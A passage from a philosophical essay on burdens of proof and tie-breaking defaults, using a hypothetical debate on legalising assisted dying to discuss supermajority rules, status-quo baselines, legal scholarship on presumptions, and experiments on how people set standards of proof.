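If both countries require 8 votes to change the law, the panel will legalise assisted dying about 11% of the time in the country with the ban, and keep it legal about 89% of the time in the other. The burden still matters when the judges lean one way. If each has a 60% chance of voting to legalise, a simple-majority rule legalises it about 75% of the time, but an 8-vote rule does so only about 30%. Real judges who hear the same speeches will tend to vote alike, which reduces the difference between the rules, and there would be no difference if all 11 always voted together.

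A supermajority rule sets how many judges must agree, whereas the threshold formula sets how sure each judge must be. A country that uses both may impose a heavier burden than it intended. Suppose there are 11 judges whose probabilities are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each votes to legalise only if his is above 0.75. Each then has a 25% chance of voting in favour. A simple majority of at least 6 will vote to legalise in about 3% of debates, and a supermajority of at least 8 will do so in only about one in 840. If the country chose both rules because wrongful deaths are especially bad, it has counted the same reason twice.

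Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, discuss an old complaint about supermajority rules, that the existing law might not get the required majority either. If legalising assisted dying takes 8 votes out of 11, a ban survives when 7 judges want to legalise it and only 4 support the ban. One remedy is to require 8 votes for either option. If the judges vote independently and are equally likely to choose either option, each option then wins about 11% of the time, and about 77% of debates end without a decision.

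No voting rule can give a minority a veto, treat both options alike and avoid declaring a tie when one side has more votes. Suppose any 4 judges on a panel of 11 can veto either option, and the panel votes 7 to 4 to legalise a practice. The 4 can block legalisation and the 7 can block a ban, so neither option can win, even though one has more votes. We can avoid this by removing the veto, which leaves simple majority rule, or by giving it only to defenders of the default.

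If the two countries belonged to a federation, no single existing law could serve as the default. Goodin and List make this point about the European Union, where any common default would favour some members' laws over others'. Requiring 8 votes for either option might work rather well here, because if the federation reached no decision, it could leave each country to make its own law.

In Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, a defender of supermajorities accepts that they break May's neutrality condition, but says this shows only that the advantage they give one side needs a justification. His example is government spending, which special interests push for, so a supermajority requirement may correct an existing bias. This seems right, but speakers in the assisted dying debate would disagree about what needs correcting. List's *What is special about the proportion?* ties one reason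 for using supermajorities to cases like jury trials, where there is a fact about whether the verdict is correct, and convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. People disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers, and the speakers on assisted dying also disagree about which error is worse.

### Unequal options and wrongs without a price

May's neutrality condition is attractive if we think of a vote as a way of treating people's preferences equally, but people may reject it on moral grounds. Someone who thinks that killing needs a justification and refraining from killing does not will see no reason to treat a vote to permit killing like a vote to forbid it. A supporter of Mill's presumption will say much the same about a vote to restrict liberty. Both must give up neutrality if they want a rule that favours one side, but they may be happy to do so,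 and May's theorem doesn't show that either is mistaken.

The threshold formula makes a different assumption, that we can measure how bad a moral error is and weigh it against others. Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* that people had greatly exaggerated how useful mathematical methods could be in court, and that even if these methods made trials more accurate, they would conflict too much with other important values to be used generally. In the debate on assisted dying, the speaker for prohibition may believe that a doctor has a duty not to kill, and that this duty can't be weighed against other considerations. The speaker for permission may say the same about a patient's right to decide. The formula can still help them see where they disagree. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgments. Similarly, a speaker who has to say whether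 a is three times b or thirty times b at least tells the judge what she is asking him to accept.

She may answer that no number is large enough. As a grows and b stays the same, a/(a + b) approaches 1, so a speaker who thinks wrongful killing is infinitely bad will ask for certainty before anyone legalises assisted dying. An opponent who thinks forcing someone to die in agony is infinitely bad will likewise ask for certainty before anyone bans it. A judge who accepted both claims would have to divide infinity by infinity, so the formula would give no threshold.

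## Whether a default can be neutral between values

A judge who cannot say how bad either error would be may look for a default that neither speaker could call biased. "Neutral" can mean three things: that the default favours neither debater, that it affects rival outlooks equally, or that people can justify it without relying on the values in dispute. A rule can be neutral in one of these ways and not in another. Suppose the chairman of a debate gives each speaker ten minutes, which he can justify without mentioning life or choice. If the case for permission depends on explaining complicated safeguards, and the case for prohibition rests on one simple principle, the time limit will hurt the speaker for permission more.

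It is harder to make a default neutral than a time limit, because a default decides who wins a drawn debate. The main candidates compare as follows:

| Default | Favours neither speaker? | Affects both outlooks equally? | Justifiable without disputed values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | No, the defender of existing law wins | Only if each outlook has about as many laws to defend | Perhaps, if the reason is the cost of change |
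| Liberty | No, the speaker for permission wins | No | No, unless an argument like de Jasay's works |
| Caution | No, once someone has said which wrong to avoid | No | No, because someone must say which wrong is worse |
| Fair coin | Yes | Yes, in the chances it gives them | Only if both speakers agree that the two laws deserve equal chances |

The status-quo default looks even-handed in the two imagined countries because it helps each speaker in one of them. In the real world, far more countries forbid assisted dying than allow it, so if they all followed this default, debates that ended in a draw would mostly leave bans in place. Still, this is the default that can most plausibly be justified without relying on disputed values, since both speakers can agree that rewriting a law is expensive. But that expense is a good enough reason to keep the existing law only in very close cases.

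### Sunstein on baselines

Sunstein attacked the idea that leaving things as they are is neutral in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) and *The Partial Constitution* (1993), where he called the mistake "status quo neutrality". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. On Sunstein's reading, the judges treated the existing distribution of wealth and bargaining power as natural, so they saw a law that left it alone as neutral and a law that changed it as partisan. But legal rules had helped create that distribution. Employers could set long hours partly because courts enforced their rights over their bakeries.

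By 1937 the Court was using a different baseline. When it upheld a minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it described very low pay as in effect a subsidy to "unconscionable employers", because the public had to support workers who could not live on their wages. A minimum wage takes money from employers to help workers if the baseline is what the market pays, but if the baseline is what workers need, the lack of a minimum wage makes the public help employers.

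Descriptions of assisted dying can change in the same way. Suppose the permissive country passed its law for only five years, and it is about to expire. The speaker for prohibition can say that keeping assisted dying legal requires a new law, because the old ban will otherwise return. The speaker for permission can say that a ban would be the change. Both descriptions are accurate. The people who drafted the expiry date decided which side would need a majority five years later, perhaps without thinking about burdens of proof.

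Speakers can also describe a restriction as a protection. A ban on assisted dying restricts a patient who wants to die, but it also protects a patient whose relatives want her to die. A speaker for the ban could therefore say that legalisation takes away from the terminally ill a protection that everyone else keeps. A speaker for permission could answer that a protection the patient may not give up is a restriction on her.

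Sunstein wanted courts to defend the baselines they used, not to do without them. The status-quo default may still need a justification, even though it is easier to apply than defaults of liberty or caution. Anyone can look up which statute is in force, whereas the other two require the judge to decide what counts as a restriction or a wrong.

### "Unless you can prove that I am wrong"

Richard Gaskins argued in *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992) that much modern argument depends on an appeal to ignorance, which a description of the book on PhilArchive puts as "I win my argument" unless "you can prove that I am wrong". Garver (1994), a review also titled *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse*, gives an example from the abortion debate. Both sides say that nobody knows when life begins. One concludes that we should give the benefit of the doubt to the view that it begins at conception,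 and the other that we should let people decide for themselves. Since both start from the same ignorance, their dispute is over who sets the default.

Gaskins thought that people often conduct this contest without admitting it. A lawyer who shifts the burden of proof can achieve as much as a new rule would, while seeming to talk only about evidence. In Garver's example, someone who wants to protect welfare recipients can argue that the government must prove its case at a hearing before it stops anyone's payments, without having to argue that recipients have a right to welfare.

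Klass and Faigenbaum (1994), in *The Enlightenment of Dialectics*, set out the kind of argument Gaskins had in mind and illustrate it with a passage from Aristotle:

1. The arguer proposes a principle that nobody can test directly. Aristotle proposes that happiness depends on virtue.
2. He offers only one alternative, which is that happiness comes by chance.
3. He has no direct evidence for either, so he makes a presumption against the alternative. It would hardly be right, Aristotle says, to leave the greatest of things to chance.
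4. He adds that his conclusion is the better or more reasonable one, since it puts happiness within reach of many people.

Either side in a debate on assisted dying could place the burden of proof on its opponent, and each argument sounds persuasive until we hear the other. A speaker for permitting it could say that a life's value depends on the person living it, that either that person or the state must judge when it is no longer worth living, and that nobody has shown that the state judges better. A speaker against it could say that all lives have equal value, that the law must either protect them all or rank them, and that nobody has shown that any life is worth less.

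### Replies to Gaskins

Several legal scholars answered Gaskins in 1994 in the Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy's *Symposium on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*. Allen (1994), in *Burdens of Proof, Uncertainty, and Ambiguity in Modern Legal Discourse*, objected that Gaskins had misdescribed trials, because burdens rarely shift during a trial, and almost always because of rules that existed before it began. One rule treats some accidents as evidence of negligence in themselves, because they do not ordinarily happen when people take care. Gaskins thought this rule helped injured plaintiffs by getting doubtful cases to a sympathetic jury. Allen replied that courts adopted it because the defendant often had all the evidence. He added that, although lawyers use the rule relatively often in medical malpractice cases, plaintiffs won only 38% of those trials in US federal courts between 1978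 and 1985, compared with 84% of suits over unpaid student loans.

These figures are some evidence against the claim that juries are soft-hearted, but they can't show that the rule is fair, because the cases that reach trial may be unusual. Allen's point about existing rules seems right, but it is compatible with Gaskins's main concern, because whoever wrote those rules had already decided which side would lose when neither had the stronger case.

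Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, distinguished risk, where we can estimate the chances, from ignorance, where we cannot. Suppose Jane tells her friends that she has left everything to one of her two sons, Tom and Bill. After her death, Tom reads the will and burns it, which would entitle him to half her estate. A court can infer that the will probably favoured Bill, and so make Tom prove that it did not. Now suppose a company routinely shreds files that would have shown whether it broke competition law, and nobody can say what was in them. The court cannot know how likely it is to be wrong wherever it places the burden, so it has to decide on grounds other than accuracy, such as fairness or the need to discourage people from destroying evidence.

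A tied debate over values is usually more like the case of the shredded files. If the judge has no idea how likely either speaker is to be right, he cannot choose a default by asking which would produce fewer errors. Solum thinks the judge can still give ordinary practical reasons for his choice, without claiming access to a hidden realm of moral truths.

Gaskins had accused Rawls and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin of relying on such a realm and then challenging their critics to disprove it. Solum thinks neither fits this description. Dworkin did say that people may have legal rights nobody can demonstrate, but he was answering an objection. His main argument describes an ideal judge, Hercules, who looks for the decision that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. Hercules gives reasons without claiming proof, much as we do when we work out why a neighbour is building a fence.

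Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Gaskins treated this ignorance as the source of the principles' authority. Solum answers that Rawls used the veil to make ideas about fairness clearer, and had to defend it with reasons that people already had some grounds to accept. A parent reasons much as Rawls did when she asks a boy who has hurt his sister how he would feel if his sister did that to him.

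Solum seems right that Rawls and Dworkin were trying to win by argument rather than by default. This weakens what Gaskins says about philosophers, but it does not help a judge who has heard good arguments on both sides and remains undecided.

Klass and Faigenbaum argue that people need to shift burdens when a decision must be both final and legitimate, which puts such a judge in a different position from a philosopher. Immanuel Kant could derive his most general moral principle by analysing the idea of duty because he did not have to settle any particular case with it. He admitted that he could not prove that human beings are free and had to presuppose it. The philosopher Charles Peirce could treat every scientific result as open to revision because scientists can keep investigating. A legislature can revise its laws too, but it must have some law on assisted dying in the meantime, and it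 must justify that law to people who would suffer under it.

### The case for equal burdens

We might avoid the problem by placing the same burden on everyone. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that unequal burdens are justified much less often than people suppose. They think we have generalised from law and formal debate, which are unusual because neither aims mainly at truth. Under one debating society's guidelines, an adjudicator may not penalise a factual error unless the other team points it out. This is a good way to test debaters, but not to find out whether they are right. Courts also sometimes put other aims ahead of truth. A New Zealand judge dismissed a charge against a man whom police had found with cannabis in his pocket, because the search had been unreasonable.

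Dare and Kingsbury allow unequal burdens of proof when safety matters more than truth. If a homeowner offers a handyman a ladder, she should show that it is safe, because we would prefer a hundred dirty gutters to one fall. But when people are mainly trying to find the truth, Dare and Kingsbury think each person should give reasons for their claims.

Dare and Kingsbury use stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of placing too heavy a burden of proof on a new theory. In the early 1980s, most doctors thought excess acid caused ulcers. Two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, linked ulcers to a bacterium, but Marshall's report was one of only eight that a national medical society rejected out of 67 submitted for its 1983 meeting. The US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994, six years after a controlled trial had supported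 them. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors demanded too much of the new theory, but they concede that safety may have justified some of the delay, since the old treatment worked fairly well and antibiotics had side effects.

The supporters of an established theory often have less work to do, but Dare and Kingsbury say this is because earlier researchers have already met the burden for them. Dare and Kingsbury accept a few exceptions where an unequal burden helps people find the truth. For example, a taxpayer has to prove her income because she has the records.

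In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) defend a more specific kind of inequality. They distinguish an attitudinal burden, to *have* enough evidence for a position, from a dialectical burden, to *provide* evidence in a discussion. Someone might have excellent evidence that the Earth is nearly round without having to provide it whenever they mention the Earth.

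They agree with Dare and Kingsbury that when truth is the only aim, both sides need equally good evidence. One side needs better evidence only when people want something besides truth and one mistake would be worse than the other. The handyman needs good evidence that the ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he can stay on the ground without evidence that it is unsafe.

Aijaz and colleagues think the burden to provide evidence is often unequal even when truth is the only aim, because nobody has time to argue about everything. If a stranger says his name is Chris, anyone who doubts it should explain why. If someone says that the Crimean War was faked, she should give her evidence before historians spend time on a reply. If one person already has the relevant records, it is quicker for her to show them than for everyone else to search. Outside institutions such as courts, these are mostly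 rules of thumb, and Aijaz and colleagues allow many exceptions.

This answers the objection that equal burdens would make discussion impossible, but it does not justify a default for debates that end in a draw. In the country with the ban, most of the audience may find legal assisted dying outrageous, so it might be efficient for its supporter to speak first. Once both speakers have made their cases and answered each other, saving time is no reason for the judge to prefer either law.

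### When one option must take effect

Aijaz and colleagues also describe a driver who is late for an appointment and comes to a fork in the road. She has to go left or right, and a wrong turn would be equally bad either way. She should therefore demand as much evidence for one road as for the other. If the evidence is equal, she can toss a coin.

Assisted dying differs from the examples of the ladder and the fork. The handyman can safely stay on the ground. The speaker for prohibition thinks the legislature can also safely wait, but his opponent says that patients suffer while it does. The driver at the fork knows that her two possible mistakes are equally bad. A judge who demands equally strong cases from both speakers assumes, without knowing, that wrongly allowing assisted dying would be as bad as wrongly prohibiting it.

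Equal burdens can also leave the judge with no winner. Suppose he requires each side to show that its position is right with a probability of at least 0.6. If he gives legalisation a probability of 0.55 and a ban 0.45, neither side meets the burden, but one of the two laws will still take effect. He could instead follow whichever case is even slightly stronger, but he would still need a default for a tie.

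Requiring both sides to give reasons is still worthwhile. In the country that bans assisted dying, a defender of the ban could no longer win by raising doubts about safeguards while ignoring patients who die in pain. In the other country, a defender of assisted dying would have to answer the worry about pressure from relatives. The judge might then be undecided less often. A legislature can impose this requirement and keep its default, because the default applies only after both sides have argued and failed to persuade the judge.

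### Agreeing before the sides are known

Another way to make a default fair is to choose it before anyone knows whom it will help. Walton asked whether people can set a burden before a dialogue begins or must do so during it. In a debating competition, the teams can easily set it beforehand by agreeing on a tie rule and then drawing lots for sides. Civil courts do something roughly similar. Allen says they try to make errors about equally common on each side, because in a typical case they have no reason to favour either party in advance.

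Legislators usually know which laws they want to change. Suppose a legislature expects 40 debates to end in a draw. A member who likes the existing law in 20 of them would win 20 under a status-quo default and would expect to win 20 if each draw were settled by a coin toss, so she can accept either rule. A reformer who likes the existing law in only 5 would win 5 under the status-quo default but would expect to win 20 by coin toss. She has a good reason to refuse the status-quo default, even though nobody chose it with assisted dying in mind.

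If the members did not know their own values, as they might not behind a thicker veil than the one in the debating competition, they would have trouble choosing at all. Solum considers three strategies for choosing in ignorance: treating every possibility as equally likely, avoiding the worst result, and aiming for the best one. He thinks nobody has shown that any of these is generally more rational than the others.

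To treat the possibilities as equally likely, the members would have to decide how to count them. If they count one outlook that favours permission and one that opposes it, each has a probability of a half. If they separate opponents who object to all killing from those who worry only about pressure on the weak, the three outlooks get a third each, and opposition becomes twice as likely as support. They could not use the minimax rule to avoid the worst result either, because the veil hides the values they would need to identify it.

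### Agreeing for different reasons

People with different values may support the same default. Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which citizens of different faiths accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Solum explains that a believer might accept these principles because of her religion, but that the public argument for them should not depend on it.

People on opposite sides of a dispute over values can support the same narrow default. Suppose assisted dying is legal and a doctor cannot tell whether a patient understands what she is asking for. A supporter and an opponent of legal assisted dying could agree that he should not act on the request until he finds out. The supporter wants the choice to be the patient's own, and the opponent wants to prevent a death that might be wrong. The default still depends on values, but they can agree on it without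 accepting each other's reasons or settling their dispute.

They are much less likely to agree on a default for the law as a whole. Both may value stability, but if the speaker for permission thinks a ban forces people to die in agony, she may not value it enough to accept the ban after a drawn debate. Her opponent may feel the same about a law that lets doctors end lives. Such agreement also depends on what people happen to believe, so it can disappear when they change their minds.

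### Admitting the value judgment

Someone can also give up neutrality and openly defend a default as a moral choice, as Nance (1994) does in *Civility and the Burden of Proof*. He argues that we should presume others have fulfilled their serious social duties until there is enough evidence that they have not. He rejects presuming nothing, since nobody has time to think through every dealing with another person from scratch. His presumption is often accurate, because a rule that most people broke would soon stop being a rule, and people sometimes behave better when others expect it of them. It also treats people with respect, as members of the community.

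Under this presumption, we should not assume that a dying woman's daughter has pressured her. The speaker for prohibition could object that if we are wrong, our courtesy to the daughter harms the mother. Nance can partly answer this objection, because the amount of evidence he requires depends on how serious the breach and its consequences would be. But we cannot use the presumption to decide whether the doctor who helps the mother die has kept his duties, because the speakers disagree about what those duties are. Nance admits that when groups have competing values, presumptions of civility become relative to the group and so less useful.

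Barnett (1994), in *The Power of Presumptions*, defends a different moral choice. US courts already give special protection to freedom of speech, and he would extend it to every other "rightful" exercise of liberty and require the government to show that a restriction was necessary and proper. This leaves open the hardest question, which is what counts as rightful. Opponents of assisted dying, for example, deny that anyone may rightfully help to end a life.

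An openly moral default has an advantage over one that people mistake for a neutral rule, because the people who lose under it can see what to argue against. Gaskins thought that burden-shifting works best when nobody draws attention to it. Garver is less sure, and suggests that a burden of proof might still work when people discuss it openly, and might be easier to negotiate than a claim about rights. That seems plausible for a waiting period, which legislators can lengthen or shorten, but less plausible for a default that would settle whether assisted dying is legal at all.

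### Who must prove where the burden lies?

If the speakers disagree about the default, they can debate that too. The speaker for permission argues for a presumption of liberty and her opponent argues for caution. If the judge finds these arguments equally good as well, he needs a default for the debate about defaults, and the speakers can disagree about that. Klass and Faigenbaum notice a similar problem with their own scheme for classifying arguments. Someone can always question the standard behind it, and answering that objection would require another scheme.

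A general rule for placing burdens would stop the regress if everyone had reason to accept it. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, looks to law for such a rule and argues that the candidates fail. These rules assign the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it, or by the consequences of a mistake. Each would be hard to apply to assisted dying, because both speakers can state their views as positive claims, can live in countries with opposite majority views, and disagree about which mistake is worse.

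A debate about defaults can have a winner even if the debate about assisted dying ended in a tie, so the regress does not make every default arbitrary. The two speakers might agree that a country should not change its law every year, or that a doctor should check whether a patient understands her request. The judge can rely on these shared points without asking who had the burden of proving them. He needs another default only if the debate about defaults also ends in a tie.

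An institution can also stop the regress by fixing a rule in advance, as courts do. This lets it reach a decision, but the losing side may still ask why that rule was the right one. If a parliament debates whether to replace its status-quo default with a presumption of liberty and the debate ends in a draw, it will ordinarily keep the status-quo default, because that is already the rule.

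## Experiments on where people place the burden

An institution can fix a default in advance, but the people who apply it may not do so as the institution intended. Experimenters have tested what people infer when a set of rules doesn't cover a case, and how sure people need to be before they rule in favour of whoever is asking for something. Most of these experiments concern imaginary farms and unpaid loans, so we should be careful in applying their results to assisted dying.

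### Filling the gaps in a list of rules

Gaus and Nichols ran experiments with 114, 49, 188 and 93 participants to see which closure principle people adopt when nobody tells them whether unlisted acts are allowed.

A typical experiment describes a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns. Some participants learn that mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, while others learn that mice must not visit them. Everyone then says whether a mouse may visit the green barn, which no rule covers. People who learned prohibitions tended to infer that it may, and people who learned permissions tended to infer that it may not.

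Nichols and Gaus (2018) had predicted this in *Unspoken Rules* by considering what a helpful teacher would say. Suppose a farm has twenty barns and mice may enter all but two. A teacher who knows the rules will save time by naming the two closed barns. If mice may enter only two, she will name the open ones. A learner who hears only prohibitions can therefore guess that everything else is allowed. Some participants explained their answers this way. One wrote that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that".

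In the first two experiments, people who had learned prohibitions leaned clearly towards liberty, but the answers of people who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. The experiment with 93 people found a large difference between the two groups. A third group in that experiment, who learned one rule of each kind, also leaned towards liberty, with answers closer to those of the people who had learned only prohibitions.

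Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic test with 80 adults in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*. On a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible), participants who learned permissions rated the new barn 1.93 on average, and those who learned prohibitions rated it 5.74. The instructions may have increased this very large difference by telling participants that the mice's rule book had only two rules. People who know that a list is complete have a good reason to draw conclusions from what it leaves out, but nobody gives us a complete list of moral rules.

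The same reasoning could affect how people read laws on assisted dying. Suppose one country forbids doctors to prescribe or administer a lethal drug, and another allows them to prescribe one to patients with less than six months to live. Neither law covers a doctor who only tells a patient which drugs would be lethal. If people read these laws as they read the rules about barns, they will tend to think the doctor may do this in the country with the ban, but not in the country that allows assisted dying. A legislature that wants to avoid this odd result should state how its law treats unlisted cases.

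Nichols and Gaus also found that people were less inclined to infer that an unlisted act was allowed when it might be harmful. Many people would therefore probably hesitate to let the doctor explain, even in the country with the ban. But the two speakers disagree about whether helping a patient to die harms her, so they may also disagree about whether to hesitate in this case.

### Is liberty the natural default?

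Brennan and Freiman object that these experiments do not show, as Gaus wanted, that the conclusions he drew from Benn's case of the man splitting pebbles are fairly uniform and universal. They seem to be right, because the main result was that people's default depends on how they learned the rules. If people had a universal intuition in favour of liberty, those who learned permissions should also have allowed the mouse into the green barn.

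Gaus could reply that the group that learned one rule of each kind still leaned towards liberty, although neither rule settled which kind of list they had been given. This is some evidence of a mild preference for liberty, at least for harmless acts among the people Gaus and Nichols recruited online, but it does not show why people have the preference. They may have carried over a habit from everyday life, where we more often learn from signs and parents what we must not do.

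Stegall and colleagues found further reasons for doubt when they taught 40 adults an obligation, that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. On average, these adults rated the green barn 4.02 out of 6 for permissibility, not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5. When asked whether the barn was forbidden, they rated it 2.68, significantly below the midpoint. They therefore leaned towards liberty, but much less strongly than those who had learned prohibitions.

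The researchers also tested 103 children between four and six years old, using simpler words:

| What the children learned about the red and yellow barns | What most said about the green barn | Share who said so |
|---|---|---|
| It's okay to go in | Not okay | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| It's not okay to go in | Okay | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Mice have to go in | Not okay | 23 of 33 (70%) |

The first of these results narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers had not yet tested all the children they planned to. But when the researchers taught obligations, children leaned towards prohibition, whereas adults had leaned towards liberty. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may enforce norms strictly or confuse what people ought to do with what they can do. They also suggest that the adults' answers may reflect the value Western cultures put on individual choice, and that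 adults in societies with stricter norms might answer more like the children.

Even if adults everywhere leaned towards liberty, this would not settle which side should lose a drawn debate. The green barn is a case the rules do not cover, whereas both countries already have a rule about assisted dying and are debating whether to change it. Someone could sensibly think both that whatever the law does not mention is allowed and that existing bans should stand until their critics win the argument. Gaus and Nichols also argue that liberty helps a society explore new circumstances, and this argument would be just as good if most people inferred that whatever the rules do not mention is forbidden.

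### How sure people need to be

Experimenters can also measure how much proof people demand from the side with the burden. The usual civil standard is "more likely than not", or about 51%, but Zamir and Ritov (2012) found in *Loss Aversion, Omission Bias, and the Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation* that people probably apply a higher one.

Researchers estimated that trial lawyers in Israel, where the official standard is "more likely than not", find for the plaintiff only when they think the claim is at least 70% likely to be true. They used a ranking method, which in its original form requires two groups of people. One group decides a case, and the other only rates how likely the plaintiff's claim is to be true. If 60 out of 100 people in the first group find for the plaintiff, the threshold is roughly the 60th-highest of 100 ratings in the second group. People don't have to state their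 own threshold, which helps if they don't know it.

In *The civil standard of proof*, Schweizer (2013) gave 160 judges and judicial clerks in Switzerland a case about a disputed loan. A Swiss civil court is officially supposed to be fully convinced before it grants a claim, and legal writers who put a number on full conviction usually set it above 90%. In the case, Mr Arnold, a business lawyer, says he lent his friend Mr Graf 20,000 francs in cash. There is no contract or receipt, but Graf's bank account shows a deposit of the same amount on the same day, and a witness says Graf told her about the loan. Graf replies that he borrowed the money from someone else, whom he will not name, and that no business lawyer would lend so much without getting it in writing.

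Participants decided the case and used a slider to show how convinced they were by the plaintiff's story. Schweizer also gave the case to 247 members of the German public, and found no significant difference between their threshold and that of the court members. He compared three ways of measuring the standard of proof:

| Method | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Ask judges and clerks what the law requires | 91% (median) |
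| Calculate it from how bad they think each error is | 51% |
| Find the level of conviction at which people grant the claim half the time | 63% |

Judges know what the law officially requires, so the first figure may only show that they can repeat it. For the second, Schweizer asked 47 people at a court seminar, most of whom had not taken part in the main study, to divide an imaginary 100,000 francs between preventing each of the four possible outcomes of a similar case. Thirty-four of them split the money equally between preventing a wrongful order to pay and preventing a wrongful refusal. They thought the two errors equally bad, so the threshold formula gives 50% for them. The whole group's average answers give 51%.

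People therefore needed more conviction to grant the claim than the seriousness of the errors seemed to justify. The gap between 51% and 63% is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error for the second figure runs from about 59% to 67%. But the two figures come mainly from different people, and Schweizer used only one set of facts. Participants who moved the slider to 60% may also have meant only that they leaned towards the plaintiff, not that they expected to be right six times out of ten.

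If the judge behaves like the people in this study, existing law has a much bigger advantage than a tie-breaking rule would give it. Suppose he changes the law only when he is at least 63% sure that the change is right. The country with the ban will then legalise assisted dying only if he puts the probability that legalisation is right at 0.63 or more, and the other country will bring back the ban only if he puts that probability at 0.37 or less. Between these figures, each country keeps the law it has. This range is more than twice as wide as the one from 0.45 to 0.55 produced by a small cost of changing the law, even though nobody chose a higher threshold.

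### Acting, losing and leaving things alone

Zamir and Ritov think the high threshold is probably due to omission bias, the tendency to prefer inaction to action even when their outcomes are swapped. Granting a claim makes someone pay, while dismissing it leaves everyone where they were, so a judge who worries more about doing harm by acting than by not acting will want more proof before granting it.

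Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave a well-known demonstration of omission bias. In one of their stories, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when his opponent orders it. Many people judged him more harshly for recommending it, though he wanted the same result in both cases. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), estimated the average effect at 0.45 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect is moderate, but its size is rather uncertain. It was stronger when people assigned blame than when they made decisions.

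Omission bias could affect the debate on assisted dying in two ways, because a doctor acts when she helps a patient die and a legislature acts when it changes the law. In a country that bans assisted dying, someone who prefers inaction in both cases will want to keep the ban. In a country that allows it, the same person will be torn, because the legislature would have to act to stop doctors from acting. Omission bias may therefore make assisted dying harder to legalise than to ban again, even if both countries officially use the same status-quo default.

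Another explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than we enjoy gaining the same thing. Zamir and Ritov argue that a successful claim feels like a loss to the defendant, while a failed one feels to the plaintiff like missing a gain. Psychologists often find that a loss matters a little over twice as much as an equal gain. If we put the cost of wrongly granting a claim at 2.25 and the cost of wrongly refusing it at 1, the threshold is

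2.25/(2.25 + 1) ≈ 0.69,

which is close to the 70% that Zamir and Ritov found.

They tried to test this explanation with a plaintiff who asked only for a declaration of his rights. Granting it would take nothing from the defendant immediately, so loss-averse people should have needed less proof, but the threshold did not change. Schweizer had more success by measuring each participant's loss aversion. He asked which coin tosses they would accept if a win paid 6 francs and a loss cost between 2 and 7. In his model, a 40-year-old male court employee who was 55% convinced had a 47% chance of granting the claim if he had no loss aversion, but only about a 25% chance if he had a lot. This is some support for the explanation, though the participants were not playing for real money.

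### Whoever starts the argument

Schweizer gave some participants a version in which Graf, the alleged borrower, went to court first and asked for a declaration that he owed nothing. The evidence about the loan was the same. Court members were on average 77% convinced by Arnold's story when Arnold sued, and 28% convinced by Graf's when Graf sued. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if who sued did not affect which story people believed. But who sued had a large effect on how much proof people required. Graf had an even chance of winning only when people were 86% convinced he was right.

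If these thresholds are accurate, whoever sues will probably lose in many cases. Suppose a judge is 40% convinced that Arnold made the loan. If Arnold sues, he falls short of the 63% he needs. If Graf sues, the judge is 60% convinced by his story, well short of the 86% he needs. Like the two speakers on assisted dying, Arnold and Graf can exchange burdens without any change in the evidence.

The figure of 86% is much less certain than the others, because only 16 of the 135 people who decided this version found for Graf. The judges may have hesitated because Swiss law allows such claims only when the plaintiff has a special reason for wanting an immediate decision, and the story did not say whether Graf had one. Members of the public probably did not know this rule but hesitated too, and Schweizer has no fully convincing explanation.

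A simpler explanation is that people expect whoever starts a dispute to prove their case. Bailenson and Rips found evidence of this when they asked people to read short conversational arguments between two speakers and say which speaker had the burden of proof. People tended to choose the one who had spoken first. This matches one of the three readings that Bodlović gives of "she who asserts must prove". It also suggests that speaking order could matter in a formal debate. In the country that allows assisted dying, the default favours the speaker for permission, but if she speaks first, some of the audience may still expect her to prove her case. The chairman can reduce this risk by telling the audience at the start which side has the burden of proof.

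### Does the verdict bend the standard?

A judge who has already chosen a winner could make his decision look easier by adjusting the standard of proof. He could treat "more likely than not" as a fairly low standard if he likes the case for legalisation, and as a higher one if he dislikes it. Psychologists have shown that people adjust their view of the evidence to fit the verdict they prefer. In *Adjusting Legal Standards*, Lavie, Ganor and Feldman tested whether people also adjust the standard of proof.

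In one study, 183 Israelis first said how confident a judge should be before finding for the plaintiff if the law requires only that her version be more probable than the defendant's. The average answer was 81%. Lawyers gave about 65%, still well above the legal threshold of just over 50%. Other participants then decided one of two cases in two stages, a week apart. One case involved an old man who may have fallen out of bed in a nursing home, and the other a buyer who said a builder had promised him a roofed parking space. At the first stage, participants could dismiss the claim if it did not meet a low standard. At the second, they heard more evidence and gave a final verdict under the ordinary civil standard.

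| Stage and decision | Strength of the claim | What the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| First: let the case continue | 65% | 55% |
| First: dismiss it | 41% | 64% |
| Final: find for the plaintiff | 76% | 79% |
| Final: find for the defendant | 35% | 73% |

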